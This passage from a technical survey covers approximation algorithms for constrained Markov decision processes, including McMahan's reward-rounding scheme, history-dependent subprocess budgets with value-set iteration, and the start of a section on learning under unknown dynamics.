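For state spaces too large for a grid, McMahan's preprint suggests learning a function that chooses the artificial budgets. In a small comparison on knapsack problems, this approach was faster than both his bicriteria algorithm and a standard FPTAS, but it exceeded the budget the most. The preprint gives no figures, and the conference version omits the comparison.

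### Randomised policies, random costs, discounting and several agents

McMahan states that his results also hold for randomised policies, random costs, discounted problems and games between several agents. He sketches each extension briefly in the appendix, without a separate theorem or full proof.

The sketch for randomised policies consists of the linear programs over probabilities mentioned earlier. Random costs must take finitely many values, and the appendix gives the new cost formula for them only under almost-sure and anytime constraints. It cites the 2024 paper for a construction similar to the one that sets the separate budgets.

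The argument for the discounted case is nearly complete. As in McMahan and Zhu's method, the planner cuts the run off once all later discounted costs total at most a small margin. With a discount factor of 0.95, costs of at most 1 per step and a margin of 0.05, it can stop after 117 steps. The cutoff also ignores later rewards, so the policy may lose a little reward, and the guarantee is no longer exactly (0, ε).

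Games are the least developed case. The aim is to find an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Assigning infeasible states the usual value of −∞ is a problem because finding an equilibrium involves averaging values over the agents' random choices. The appendix suggests either requiring the equilibrium value to exceed some threshold or first identifying which states are nearly feasible, but it does not analyse the error or running time of either method.

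## Rounding reward to keep strictly within budget

McMahan's 2024 scheme never exceeds the budget and gives up at most ε of the reward, whereas the bicriteria algorithm, published a year later, keeps the optimal reward but may exceed the budget. The scheme is an FPTAS for deterministic policies under a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint. For expectation constraints, it settled a question open since Feinberg's 2000 hardness proof.

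The scheme rounds rewards and leaves costs exact. This avoids the sudden losses that a slightly smaller budget can cause, because the optimal value is continuous in the rewards.

### The cheapest way to earn a given reward

The original problem is to maximise reward under a cost limit. McMahan reverses it:

minimise C(π) subject to V(π) ≥ v

He calls the original a packing problem and the reversed one a covering problem. In the X/Y example, the costly option costs 2 in either state and raises the reward from 2 to 10 in X and from 1 to 4 in Y. The minimum mean cost for each required reward is:

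| Required mean reward v | Minimum mean cost | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 0 | free option in both states |
| above 1.5, up to 5.5 | 1 | costly option in X only |
| above 5.5, up to 7 | 2 | costly option in both states |
| above 7 | ∞ | none |

With a budget of 1, the largest reward whose minimum cost fits is 5.5, which is the optimum V\* of the original problem.

Any solution π of the covering problem with v = V\* also solves the original problem. Some policy earns V\* within the budget B, so the minimum cost of earning at least V\* is at most B. Since π has this minimum cost, it is feasible. It also earns at least V\*, and no feasible policy earns more than V\*, so π is optimal.

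A solution to the original problem may not solve the covering problem. For example, if two solutions to the original problem both earn a reward of 5.5, one at a cost of 0.8 and the other at a cost of 1, only the first solves the covering problem.

The planner does not know V\* in advance. It computes the minimum cost C̄₁(s₁, v) for every possible v and then looks up

V\* = max { v : C̄₁(s₁, v) ≤ B }

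### Value demands

A value demand is a minimum reward that the planner requires from one particular future state onward. It plays the part that an artificial budget plays in the bicriteria algorithm. In state s with a current demand of v, the planner picks an action a and a demand v(s′) for every next state, subject to

rₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≥ v

If the agent earns at least v(s′) from each next state, it earns at least v from s. Under an expectation constraint, the minimum cost follows from

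C̄ₕ(s, v) = min [ cₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · C̄ₕ₊₁(s′, v(s′)) ]

After the last step there is no more reward to come, so the cost is 0 if v ≤ 0 and ∞ otherwise.

In the X/Y example, the first action earns nothing, so a demand of 5.5 requires ½·v(X) + ½·v(Y) ≥ 5.5, or v(X) + v(Y) ≥ 11. Y can supply at most 4, so X must supply at least 7, and only the costly option at X earns that much. Meeting the demand therefore costs at least ½·2 = 1. The demands v(X) = 10 and v(Y) = 1 achieve this minimum.

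McMahan proves the method correct with two inductions, similar to those for artificial budgets. The planner can copy any policy by setting each demand to what that policy earns from the next state, so its minimum cost is never higher than the policy's. Any plan with finite cost earns at least its demand. To carry out the plan, the agent starts with a demand of V\* and replaces it with v(s′) whenever it reaches a new state s′.

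The same obstacles arise here. The number of possible demands can grow exponentially, and choosing demands for all next states together is a knapsack problem, where the goal is now to reach a target value at the lowest weight. McMahan again handles the next states one at a time and rounds.

### Rounding the demands down

Let r_max be the largest absolute reward of a single step, and let ⌊x⌋ be x rounded down to a multiple of ℓ. The approximate planner works as follows:

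1. Set ℓ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1), and list the multiples of ℓ from −H·r_max to H·r_max as possible demands.
2. For each step, state, demand v and action, start with a partial value of u = rₕ(s, a). After assigning a demand v(t) to next state t, replace u with ⌊u + Pₕ(t | s, a)·v(t)⌋.
3. After all S next states, accept the demands if u ≥ v − ℓ(S + 1), and record the accepted choice with the lowest cost.
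4. Start the policy with the largest demand whose minimum cost is at most B. If there is none, report that no feasible policy exists.

The paper's printed recursion compares u with v itself, but its text and proofs use the tolerance of ℓ(S + 1).

Rounding down can only lower the minimum cost. If the exact planner accepts certain demands, rounding them all down reduces their mean by at most ℓ, and rounding the partial value S times removes at most another Sℓ. The tolerance covers both losses, so the approximate planner accepts the same action with the rounded demands. By induction, these lower demands cost no more to meet at the next step. Hence

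Ĉₕ(s, ⌊v⌋) ≤ C̄ₕ(s, v)

where Ĉ is the minimum cost in the rounded problem. At the start, a demand of ⌊V\*⌋ therefore costs at most B. Because the planner never rounds a cost, the cost it computes is the true cost of the policy, and the policy is feasible without any margin. The report that no feasible policy exists is also exact. Every policy meets the lowest demand on the list, so if even that demand costs more than B, so does every policy.

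The reward can fall short of the demand by at most ℓ(S + 1) at each step. The starting demand is at least ⌊V\*⌋, which is less than ℓ below V\*. Over H steps this gives

V(π) ≥ V\* − ℓ − ℓ(S + 1)H = V\* − ε

In the X/Y example with ε = 1.4, the rounding unit is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.6, as in the bicriteria algorithm. At the second step, the costly option in X meets demands of up to 10.6, and the free option in Y meets demands of up to 1.6. At the first step, X brings the partial value to 5.3, which is rounded down to 5.2, and Y brings it to 6.0. The planner therefore estimates that a demand of 6.6 can be met at a cost of 1. The resulting policy earns only 5.5, but that is the true optimum, and its cost is exactly 1. With the same ε, the bicriteria algorithm's policy has a cost of 2.

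The planner can lose reward when two policies' rewards round to the same value. Suppose a one-step problem has a budget of 1 and two actions, which earn 5.58 at a cost of 1 and 5.52 at a cost of 0.4. With ℓ = 0.1, both rewards round down to 5.5, so the planner takes the lower-cost action. It gives up 0.06 of reward and leaves 0.6 of the budget unspent.

### Running time and large rewards

The number of demands grows as H²S·r_max/ε, and so does the number of partial values. The total running time is

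O( H⁷ · S⁵ · A · r_max³ / ε³ )

For the 10-state problem used to time the bicriteria algorithm, now with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the grid again has about 44,200 points and planning again takes 22 years.

An appendix to the paper shows how to remove one factor from the running time by working with differences. The planner starts from the demand v, subtracts the weighted demand of each next state, and checks whether the remainder is at most rₕ(s, a) + ℓ. This check no longer involves v, so the planner can use one table for all demands. This reduces the running time to O(H⁵S⁴A·r_max²/ε²), or a little over four hours in the example. McMahan leaves open whether an even faster scheme exists.

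Both versions take polynomial time only if the rewards are at most polynomial in the input size. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because multiplying all the values in a knapsack problem by a huge number makes any fixed additive error negligible relative to the values.

For non-negative rewards, a geometric grid avoids this limit. Its points are

v_min, v_min/(1 − ℓ), v_min/(1 − ℓ)², …

with the same formula for ℓ, which is now a ratio. Rounding a demand down to this grid removes at most a fraction ℓ of it. The planner accepts a choice if u ≥ v·(1 − ℓ)^(S+1), and the errors multiply instead of adding up:

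V(π) ≥ V\* · (1 − ℓ)^((S+1)H+1) ≥ V\*(1 − ε)

The lowest grid point is v_min = p_min^H · r_min, which is how much the smallest reward adds to the mean if it is earned only on the least likely run. The grid works only if p_min and r_min are the smallest positive probability and reward, and if 0 is included as a separate point. The paper defines p_min and r_min as plain minimums, which can be 0.

The running time is

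O( H⁷ · S⁵ · A · log(r_max / (r_min · p_min))³ / ε³ )

In the 10-state example, raising the largest reward from 1 to a million adds about 31,000 points to the geometric grid, while the arithmetic grid grows from 44,200 points to 44 billion.

Negative rewards rule out a relative guarantee, because gains and losses can cancel just as costs and refunds can.

### Which criteria qualify

The scheme works for any cost criterion that McMahan calls time-space recursive. "Time" means that the cost from step h onward depends only on the current cost and on the probabilities and future costs of the next states, and never falls when one of those future costs rises. "Space" means that the planner can combine the next states one at a time:

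G(t) = α( β(Pₕ(t | s, a), Cₕ₊₁(t)), G(t + 1) ), with G(S + 1) = 0

The future cost is then G(1). The function β weights the cost of one next state, and α, which must be non-decreasing, adds the weighted cost to the rest.

Expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints all satisfy this condition, with the same combining functions as in the bicriteria algorithm, where α is f and β(p, x) is g(p)·x. The almost-sure version again needs a correction for negative costs. Unlike the bicriteria algorithm's condition, this one does not require the functions to be 1-Lipschitz, because there are no rounding errors in the costs to control.

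The definition also covers other criteria, such as entropic risk, log E[e^cost], which gives extra weight to high-cost runs. Setting β(p, x) = p(eˣ − 1) and α(x, y) = log(eʸ + x) expresses it in the required form, so a planner can use the same algorithm to keep entropic risk strictly within budget.

### Why the scheme stops at one constraint

For each state and demand, the planner keeps only the lowest-cost plan. With two costs, there may be no plan that is lowest in both. If one plan has costs (1, 3) and another has costs (3, 1), either may be the one that fits within the budgets, depending on the costs the agent incurs elsewhere. The planner would have to keep both, and the number of plans it must keep can grow exponentially.

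No refinement can fully remove this limitation unless P = NP, because an FPTAS for two constraints would have to find a feasible policy whenever one exists, and McMahan and Zhu proved that task NP-hard. McMahan notes that the method does extend to lists of costs with a total order, meaning that any two lists can be ranked. One example is lexicographic order, which compares the first costs and uses the second to break ties, but it does not enforce two separate budgets.

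McMahan later named two further gaps: chance constraints, and anytime expectation constraints, which amount to one constraint per step.

The planner extends more easily to random costs and discounting. If each action has n possible costs, the planner sets a separate demand for each combination of cost and next state, uses ℓ = ε/(H(nS + 1) + 1), and takes about n³ times as long. For discounted problems, it cuts the run off after finitely many steps, as the other algorithms do. Because the budget is strict, a zero-cost action must always be available after the cut-off so that the agent cannot overspend.

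### An earlier scheme without memory

Two years earlier, in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, Khonji (2022) had minimised cost subject to a minimum reward for each next state and treated the choice as a knapsack problem. His scheme also covers limits on the probability of entering a risky state, but it assumes "local transitions", meaning that at any step each state shares possible future states with at most a constant number of others.

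The assumption is needed because Khonji's policies choose one action for each state and step, regardless of what happened before. Suppose the agent reaches X or Y with equal probability and then always moves to Z, where it can earn 1 at no cost or 4 at a cost of 2. With a mean-cost budget of 1, the best plan places a demand of 4 on Z after X and a demand of 1 after Y, for a mean reward of 2.5. A policy that ignores the past must choose the same action in both cases, so it can only take the zero-cost action and earn 1. States that share a successor can thus place conflicting demands on it.

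McMahan's agent keeps track of its current demand, so it can act differently in Z depending on where it came from. This removes the need for local transitions. However, McMahan's scheme cannot find a policy without memory.

### Exact and heuristic methods

Mixed-integer programming finds the best deterministic policy without memory, and it can handle several constraints. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, developed this approach for discounted problems. They start from the linear program for the occupancy measure q and add a variable z(s, a) for each state and action, which must be 0 or 1:

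- Σₐ z(s, a) ≤ 1 for each state s
- q(s, a) ≤ M · z(s, a) for each state s and action a

The first condition allows at most one action in each state, and the second forces q to 0 for every other action. M must be large enough not to exclude the best policy. With a discount factor of γ, M = 1/(1 − γ) is enough because the discounted number of visits cannot exceed it.

M is harder to choose without discounting. *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Schmalz and Trevizan, covers agents that continue until they reach a goal. Schmalz and Trevizan prove that p_min⁻ⁿ is a valid M for n non-goal states, and that some problems need an M this large. With p_min = 0.1 and ten such states, M is 10 billion. A solver that treats z = 0.000001 as 0 would then allow 10,000 visits to an action that is supposed to be switched off, and the policy would no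 longer be deterministic. They avoid M by using a standard solver feature that allows only one variable in a group to be positive.

They also show why requiring a deterministic policy can be expensive. In their example, a trip may use at most 5 units of fuel and 5 units of time on average:

| Option | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

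Choosing slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4 costs 2.6 in money on average and satisfies both limits, although every trip violates one of them. The only feasible deterministic choice is medium, which costs 7.

Such problems are also difficult for the heuristic search in Hong and Williams's *An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies* (2023). "Anytime" here means that the algorithm can be stopped early and return the best policy found so far, and is unrelated to anytime constraints. According to Schmalz and Trevizan, the method first solves a relaxed problem, then uses the result to guide its search for the best deterministic policy. It performs well on many problems but fails when the relaxation is a poor guide, which happens when the constraints are hard to satisfy together. In the trip example, putting prices on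 fuel and time gives a lower bound of at most 2.6, far below the true minimum of 7. Schmalz and Trevizan's own search, which expands only the states that promising policies reach, outperformed the other planners on problems of this kind.

The loss from avoiding randomness is often much smaller. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compared randomised and deterministic policies for agents that observe their state imperfectly. The difference in value was very small in all but two of the finite-horizon test problems, but many deterministic policies for infinite horizons were substantially worse.

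McMahan's scheme guarantees a polynomial running time, while mixed-integer programming and heuristic search do not. His paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how fast the scheme runs in practice compared with these methods.

### Stochastic programs with a single number as state

The approximation schemes of Halman and co-authors for a single resource, such as warehouse stock, rely on a small set of points chosen so that the value function grows by at most a factor K from one point to the next. For values between 1 and a million and K = 1.1, about 145 points are enough. When more stock is always worth more, the set roughly gives the least stock needed for each level of value. McMahan's table of minimum costs for each value demand has the same form.

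These schemes do not carry over directly, because a constrained Markov decision process has an environment state as well as a budget. In the warehouse, the stock left after a decision and a random sale passes to the next step, and the planner has nothing to divide among possible outcomes. Under an expectation constraint, the planner must divide the budget among them.

Adding a second number to the state can also make the guarantee impossible. Halman and Nannicini prove that their model with two-dimensional states has no polynomial-time approximation scheme if the algorithm can only look up costs one point at a time. Even approximating some two-dimensional convex functions takes exponential space. This result does not apply to McMahan's problem because its environment states form a finite list that the planner can go through one by one.

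### Lost reward or overspending

Rounding reward is the better choice when the agent has a single budget it must not exceed, such as the fuel in a car's tank. The car arrives slightly later than it could have, but it doesn't run out of fuel. With several constraints or a chance constraint, a polynomial-time planner for deterministic policies cannot guarantee strict feasibility, so the user has to accept either an overspend or a method that may take exponential time.

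Where both schemes apply, the choice depends on whether losing reward or exceeding the budget is worse. Suppose an ambulance service maximises the number of patients it reaches each day within a daily budget in dollars. With ε = 0.1, rounding reward could mean reaching one fewer patient every ten days, whereas rounding costs could exceed the budget by ten cents a day, so rounding costs is better. If the reward is instead a delivery company's profit and the cost is the number of people its vehicles injure, rounding reward is better for the same ε.

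A user can also run both planners and compare the results. In the X/Y example with ε = 1.4, the bicriteria planner uses one more unit of cost than the strict planner and gains 1.5 more units of reward, whereas the first unit of cost raised the reward by 4.

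## Budgets that must hold after every history

An expectation constraint limits the mean cost from the start of a run, so a policy can offset dangerous behaviour in some situations with low costs in others. Gan and Mandal's subprocess-constrained processes prevent this by limiting the expected future cost after every history that can occur. Under such limits, policies that ignore the past can earn less reward than policies with memory, and finding the best one is NP-hard. A planner can, however, find a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time.

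### How low costs pay for high ones

In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A gives a higher reward, but it is rocky with probability ½, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80 percent of the time, and the budget for expected damage is 5.

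Driving through tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. Both reports are equally likely, so the mean is 5, and the best policy takes A whatever the sensor reports. So in half of all runs, the rover enters A with an expected cost of 8 when it could have taken a safe tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". In their tests on six tasks, a standard planner for expectation constraints broke the limit partway through 36 to 75 percent of runs.

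Replanning after the sensor report is a poor remedy. In a simplified version of the cave problem, it prevented violations but cut the mean reward from 12 to about 6. A policy that accounted for the later limits from the start earned 10.

An unlikely event can remove the limit altogether. In an example from Chong and colleagues, the expected fraction of time a lottery player spends broke must be at most 0.3. If the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, their formula raises the limit after a win to about 100. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so the winner is allowed to squander everything.

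### A budget for every state

Gan and Mandal give each state s its own budget B(s). Let C(π | h) be the expected discounted cost of policy π after history h, counted from the current step onward:

C(π | h) = E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) + γ·c(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²·c(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … | h ]

The problem is then:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π | h) ≤ B(s) for every history h that can occur and ends in s

Here V(π) is the expected discounted reward, and every reward and cost lies between −1 and 1. The start of the run counts as a history, so the model includes the ordinary expectation constraint. Each budget covers only future costs, so with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 5 in every state, an agent can incur a cost of 0.5 at every step forever, because the discounted cost from any point onward is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

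Gan and Mandal give online services as an application. An operator monitors reliability continuously, so a service should avoid congested states from which it will probably fail too many requests, even if the forecast at the start was acceptable.

Separate budgets also help when the agent cannot control a cost. In the earlier example from *On constrained Markov decision processes*, no policy would be feasible if the 12.5 percent limit on time in bad states applied everywhere, because half of all runs enter a group of states where they exceed the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only the consequences of decisions. A user can do this by raising the budget at the start and in the uncontrollable group, and keeping it at 12.5 percent where the agent has a choice.

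The stricter limits can reduce reward. In the earlier X/Y example, limiting the expected cost from each of the two states to 1 lowers the best reward from 5.5 to 4.25.

### One state with two histories

A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time the agent reaches a given state. Ordinary discounted problems with an expectation constraint always have an optimal stationary policy. Gan and Mandal show with a small example that this fails when the cost of every continuation must stay within a limit.

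The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃. There the agent chooses action a, which has reward 0 and cost 0, or action b, which has reward 1 and cost 1. The run then ends. The budgets are B(s₁) = 0 and B(s₂) = B(s₃) = 1.

Suppose a stationary policy plays b with probability q. The expected discounted cost from s₁ is γq, which must be at most 0, so q = 0 and the policy earns nothing. A policy that remembers its start can play a after s₁ and b after s₂. It meets every limit and earns

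½·0 + ½·γ·1 = γ/2

or 0.45 when γ = 0.9. Adding the step number to a stationary policy's information does not help, because the agent always reaches s₃ at the second step. A small permitted violation barely helps either. If the cost from s₁ may be 0.01, a stationary policy can earn only 0.01.

The earlier argument for ignoring the past fails here. Applying it would replace this policy with one that plays b half the time after either start. The mean reward and cost would stay the same, but the expected cost from s₁ would rise from 0 to γ/2. Averaging over histories preserves a limit on the overall mean but can violate a limit on an individual history.

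An agent also needs memory to keep to earlier limits. If it replanned in s₃ and considered only B(s₃), it would always play b. After s₁, that choice would exceed the limit that applied one step earlier.

### Why stationary policies are hard to optimise

Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard for every fixed discount factor, even when certain constant errors in both reward and cost are allowed. They prove this by translating gap 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a process with budgets.

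A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", as in "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. In gap 3-SAT, either some assignment of the variables makes every clause true, or no assignment makes more than a fixed fraction, such as 90 percent, of the clauses true. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard for any fraction between 7/8 and 1.

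The process has a state for every clause, literal and variable:

1. From the start, the agent moves to a clause at random.
2. It picks one of the clause's three literals or ends the run.
3. A plain literal brings a reward of γ and a cost of γ, while a negated literal brings neither. The agent then moves to the literal's variable.
4. At the variable, it plays "true", which earns and costs nothing, or "false", which earns 1 and costs 1. The run ends.

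The budget is γ at plain literals. Everywhere else it is 2, which no policy can exceed.

Suppose a stationary policy chooses "false" at a variable with probability q. The expected cost from a plain literal of that variable is γ + γq, so the policy can visit the literal only if q = 0. The expected reward from a negated literal is γq, which equals γ only if q = 1. A clause therefore yields the full reward of γ only through a literal that is true under the policy's choices. If some assignment makes every clause true, the best stationary policy earns γ³, since the agent reaches the literals after two steps.

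If no such assignment exists, some clauses must yield less reward. With γ = 0.9 and every expected cost allowed to exceed its budget by up to 0.045, the policy can visit plain literals with q up to 0.05. If at most 90 percent of the clauses can be true, the policy earns at most (0.9 + 0.05)·γ³ = 0.693, compared with γ³ = 0.729 for a satisfiable formula. An algorithm that came within 0.018 of the best stationary reward would therefore solve gap 3-SAT.

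This process is trivial for a policy with memory, which can play "true" after a plain literal and "false" after a negated one, even when both lead to the same variable. The expected cost from every literal is then exactly γ, and the policy earns γ³ on every formula. The hardness comes from requiring the policy to make the same choice at a variable regardless of the history that led there.

### Achievable pairs of reward and cost

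The number of histories grows exponentially with time, so a planner cannot list a separate action for each. Gan and Mandal instead compute a value set for every state, which contains all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that feasible policies can achieve from that state onward.

In the two-start example, the value sets are:

- s₃: all pairs (q, q) with q between 0 and 1
- s₂: all pairs (γq, γq), since the budget of 1 excludes none of them
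- s₁: only (0, 0), because the budget is 0

Averaging the best pairs from s₁ and s₂ gives the optimal reward of γ/2.

A Bellman update computes the value set of a state from those of its next states. Suppose U(s′) is the current estimate of the value set at s′. The updated set Φ(U)(s) contains every pair v of the form

v = Σₐ π(a) · [ (r(s, a), c(s, a)) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · w(a, s′) ]

where π is any choice of action probabilities, subject to two conditions:

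- w(a, s′) belongs to U(s′) for every action and next state that can occur
- the cost in v is at most B(s)

The pair w(a, s′) is the reward and cost that the agent aims for after taking a and reaching s′. Φ maps the true value sets to themselves. It keeps every pair in these sets because the continuation of a feasible policy is itself feasible. It adds no new pairs because the agent can achieve any pair in the output by choosing its first action according to π and then following a feasible policy that achieves w(a, s′).

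*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) proves a similar set-valued equation for problems with several objectives and no budgets. The second condition adds the budgets and changes how the iteration behaves.

### Shrinking the value sets

Ordinary value iteration for discounted problems can start from any guess. Each Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates always converge to the same solution.

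Φ is not a contraction in general, because a budget can turn a small difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. Suppose a state s has one action, which has zero cost and leads to s′, and let γ = 0.9 and B(s) = 0.9. If U(s′) contains only the pair (0, 1), the update gives (0, 0.9), which is within the budget. If U(s′) contains only (0, 1.001), the updated cost is 0.9009, which exceeds the budget, so the new set at s is empty.

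The equation can also have several solutions. Assigning the empty set to every state always solves it, because an agent with no permitted continuations has no permitted actions. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025), which developed the method for games, gives an example in which two players can each earn 3 by always cooperating. The iteration never finds this outcome if it starts by valuing future play at 0 for both players.

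The planner avoids such solutions by starting with sets that are too large. Every discounted reward or cost lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the first estimate for each state is the square of all pairs in this range. Larger input sets can only lead to larger output sets, which has two consequences:

- the estimates never grow from one round to the next
- they always contain the true value sets

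After k rounds, an estimate contains the pairs the agent could achieve while obeying the budgets for k steps, if it could then collect any pair in the square. Further rounds remove pairs that depend on later collecting a pair the agent cannot achieve. Gan and Mandal prove that the estimates converge to the true value sets, which are the largest bounded solution of the equation.

One can prove that every pair in a bounded solution is achievable by constructing a policy that follows the chosen pairs w from step to step. After T steps, any remaining error is discounted by γᵀ, so it vanishes as T grows.

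### Rounding value sets to a grid

Exact iteration may never finish, and the shapes of the value sets can become exponentially complicated. The approximate planner therefore describes each set by points on a square grid with spacing

ℓ = (1 − γ) · min(ε, β/2)

where ε is the permitted loss of reward and β the permitted violation. After each update, it expands the new set by ℓ in every direction, keeps the grid points inside and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

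This rounding never discards an achievable pair. Each pair in the exact update lies in a grid square whose corners are at most ℓ away, so the rounding keeps all four corners. Every round except the last removes at least one grid point from some state's set, so if each state starts with N grid points, the iteration stops after at most about S·N rounds.

To test a grid point, the planner looks for action probabilities π(a) and future pairs w(a, s′) that produce a pair within ℓ of that point. The update is nonlinear because it multiplies these unknowns together, but a change of variables removes the products, as with occupancy measures. Each w(a, s′) is a weighted average of grid points, and the planner treats the product of π(a) and each weight as a single unknown. It can then test each grid point with one linear program.

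The resulting policy is an (ε, β)-bicriteria approximation, meaning that it earns at least V\* − ε and its expected future cost is at most B(s) + β after every history that can occur. V\* is the best reward that any policy, with or without memory, can earn while obeying the budgets exactly. If the value set at the start state becomes empty, the planner correctly reports that no feasible policy exists.

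For a fixed γ, the running time is polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and 1/β, but it can be large in the worst case. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the spacing is 0.01 and each state starts with about 4 million grid points. Four states could require 16 million rounds of 16 million linear programs each. Halving both ε and β quadruples the number of grid points, and raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000. A second kind of cost adds a dimension to the grid, which increases the 4 million points to 8 billion.

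To avoid testing every point, Gan and Mandal's published code starts with one grid square and searches beyond each edge of the current shape for the farthest permitted grid point. It adds any point it finds and stops when no permitted points remain outside the shape. In the paper's example, with four states and five actions, the iteration finished after 37 rounds. The paper gives no running times or comparison with other planners, so it is unclear how large a problem the code can handle.

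Gan and Majumdar prove that polynomial-time algorithms for games must allow some budget violation unless P = NP, because without it even finding a solution within a constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard. Gan and Mandal prove hardness only for stationary policies, which leaves open whether a polynomial-time planner with memory could meet the budgets exactly.

### Carrying a target pair

The agent does not need to store its whole history. It carries a target pair of reward and cost, which it updates at every step:

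1. It starts with the highest-reward pair in the value set of the start state.
2. It solves a linear program that splits the target into action probabilities and a new target for each action and next state.
3. It draws an action, observes the next state and adopts the corresponding target.

In the two-start example with exact value sets, the agent reaches s₃ with a target of (0, 0) after s₁ and (1, 1) after s₂, so it plays a after s₁ and b after s₂.

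With rounded sets, each split may miss its target by up to ℓ. Later errors count for less because of discounting, so the total is at most

ℓ + γℓ + γ²ℓ + … = ℓ / (1 − γ) ≤ min(ε, β/2)

The reward therefore falls short of its target by at most ε. A target's cost can exceed the budget by up to ℓ, and the total violation, including accumulated error, is at most β. At every step, the agent must choose new targets from the computed value sets. If it used exact splits, the targets could move outside those sets until no policy could achieve them.

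The target works like an artificial budget, but it specifies a reward as well as a cost. Memory makes planning easier because the agent can pursue different targets in the same state. The planner can then update each state's value set from those of its next states, without finding one action rule that suits every history.

Randomisation also makes the value sets convex, which allows linear programming. Finding the best deterministic policy remains NP-hard even with memory, because if every budget except the one at the start is too loose to matter, the problem has only an ordinary expectation constraint and the earlier knapsack reduction applies.

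Neural networks can also learn policies under cost limits for individual states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses one network for the policy and another to compute a Lagrange multiplier for each state. If the policy network receives only the current state, it cannot distinguish the two histories in the two-start example.

### Future cost and spent cost

An anytime budget limits the cost accumulated so far on every run, whereas a subprocess budget limits the mean discounted future cost. Neither implies the other. With γ = 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step always satisfies a subprocess budget of 5 but exceeds an anytime budget of 5 after ten steps. Conversely, an agent can satisfy an anytime budget of 5 by incurring no cost until it reaches a crowded area, then a cost of 1 per step for five steps. Its discounted future cost on arrival is about 4.1, which would violate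 a subprocess budget of 2 there.

Subprocess budgets also allow the agent to average over its own random choices. In the earlier one-step example, choosing slow or fast with equal probability satisfies a subprocess budget of 1, because the expected cost before the choice is 1 and no cost remains afterwards. Under an anytime budget of 1, the agent can never choose fast, because fast costs 2.

The approximation guarantees differ accordingly. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm produces a deterministic policy that keeps the actual cost of every run within B + ε and loses no reward. Gan and Mandal's algorithm may lose up to ε of the reward and limits only expected costs, so it would be a poor choice for a car's fuel tank. An anytime budget is unsuitable for limiting the risk to people near a robot, because a robot that has been careful elsewhere would be allowed to impose a high risk on them.

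Ho and colleagues require that, after every history, the discounted cost so far plus the expected discounted cost to come stay within the original budget. A costly action uses up budget for the rest of the run, so randomising cannot increase the reward and some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the agent sees the true state and costs are fixed and never negative, this rule is equivalent to an anytime budget on discounted cost. When the state is hidden, as in the cave, unlucky runs can still exceed the budget.

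Their planner never broke this rule in the six tests, but the amount of reward it lost varied widely. In a task where a rover collects rock samples, it earned 11.77, compared with 11.98 for the standard planner. In a larger version of the cave problem, it earned 1.03 instead of 1.61. The planner may also never finish, because proving that a policy stays within budget forever can require an unlimited search.

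## Learning when the environment is unknown

The planning algorithms so far take every transition probability and cost as input. A learning algorithm has to estimate these from experience, and its estimation errors add to any budget violation the planning algorithm allows.

In the two-step slow/fast example with an expected-cost budget of 1.2, the best randomised policy plays fast 1.2 times on average and earns 4.4. A learner that tries fast 100 times estimates its mean cost of 1 with a standard error of 0.1. If the estimate is 0.9, the learner plays fast 1.2/0.9 = 1.33 times on average and exceeds the budget by 0.13. If the estimate is 1.1, it plays fast only 1.09 times, stays within budget and earns 4.18. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 trials.

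Most learning results are for expectation constraints with randomised policies, where planning is easy and the difficulty is estimation. For anytime budgets, the sample bound given earlier applies when the state includes the rounded totals.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Researchers distinguish two goals for the policy π that the learner finally returns:

- relaxed feasibility: V(π) ≥ V\* − ε and C(π) ≤ B + ε
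- strict feasibility: V(π) ≥ V\* − ε and C(π) ≤ B

The learner need only achieve its goal with high probability, because an unlucky sample can always mislead it. Neither goal limits the costs it incurs while learning.

The difficulty of strict feasibility depends on the Slater constant ζ, the largest possible margin below the budget. In the example, playing slow twice has zero cost, so ζ = 1.2. With several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) uses the policy whose smallest margin is as large as possible. A policy 0.5 below its fuel budget and 0.02 below its emissions budget has a margin of only 0.02.

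The number of samples needed also depends on how the learner gets them. A generative model is a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. An online learner has to play whole episodes and sees only the states it reaches.

### Estimating a model and pricing its costs

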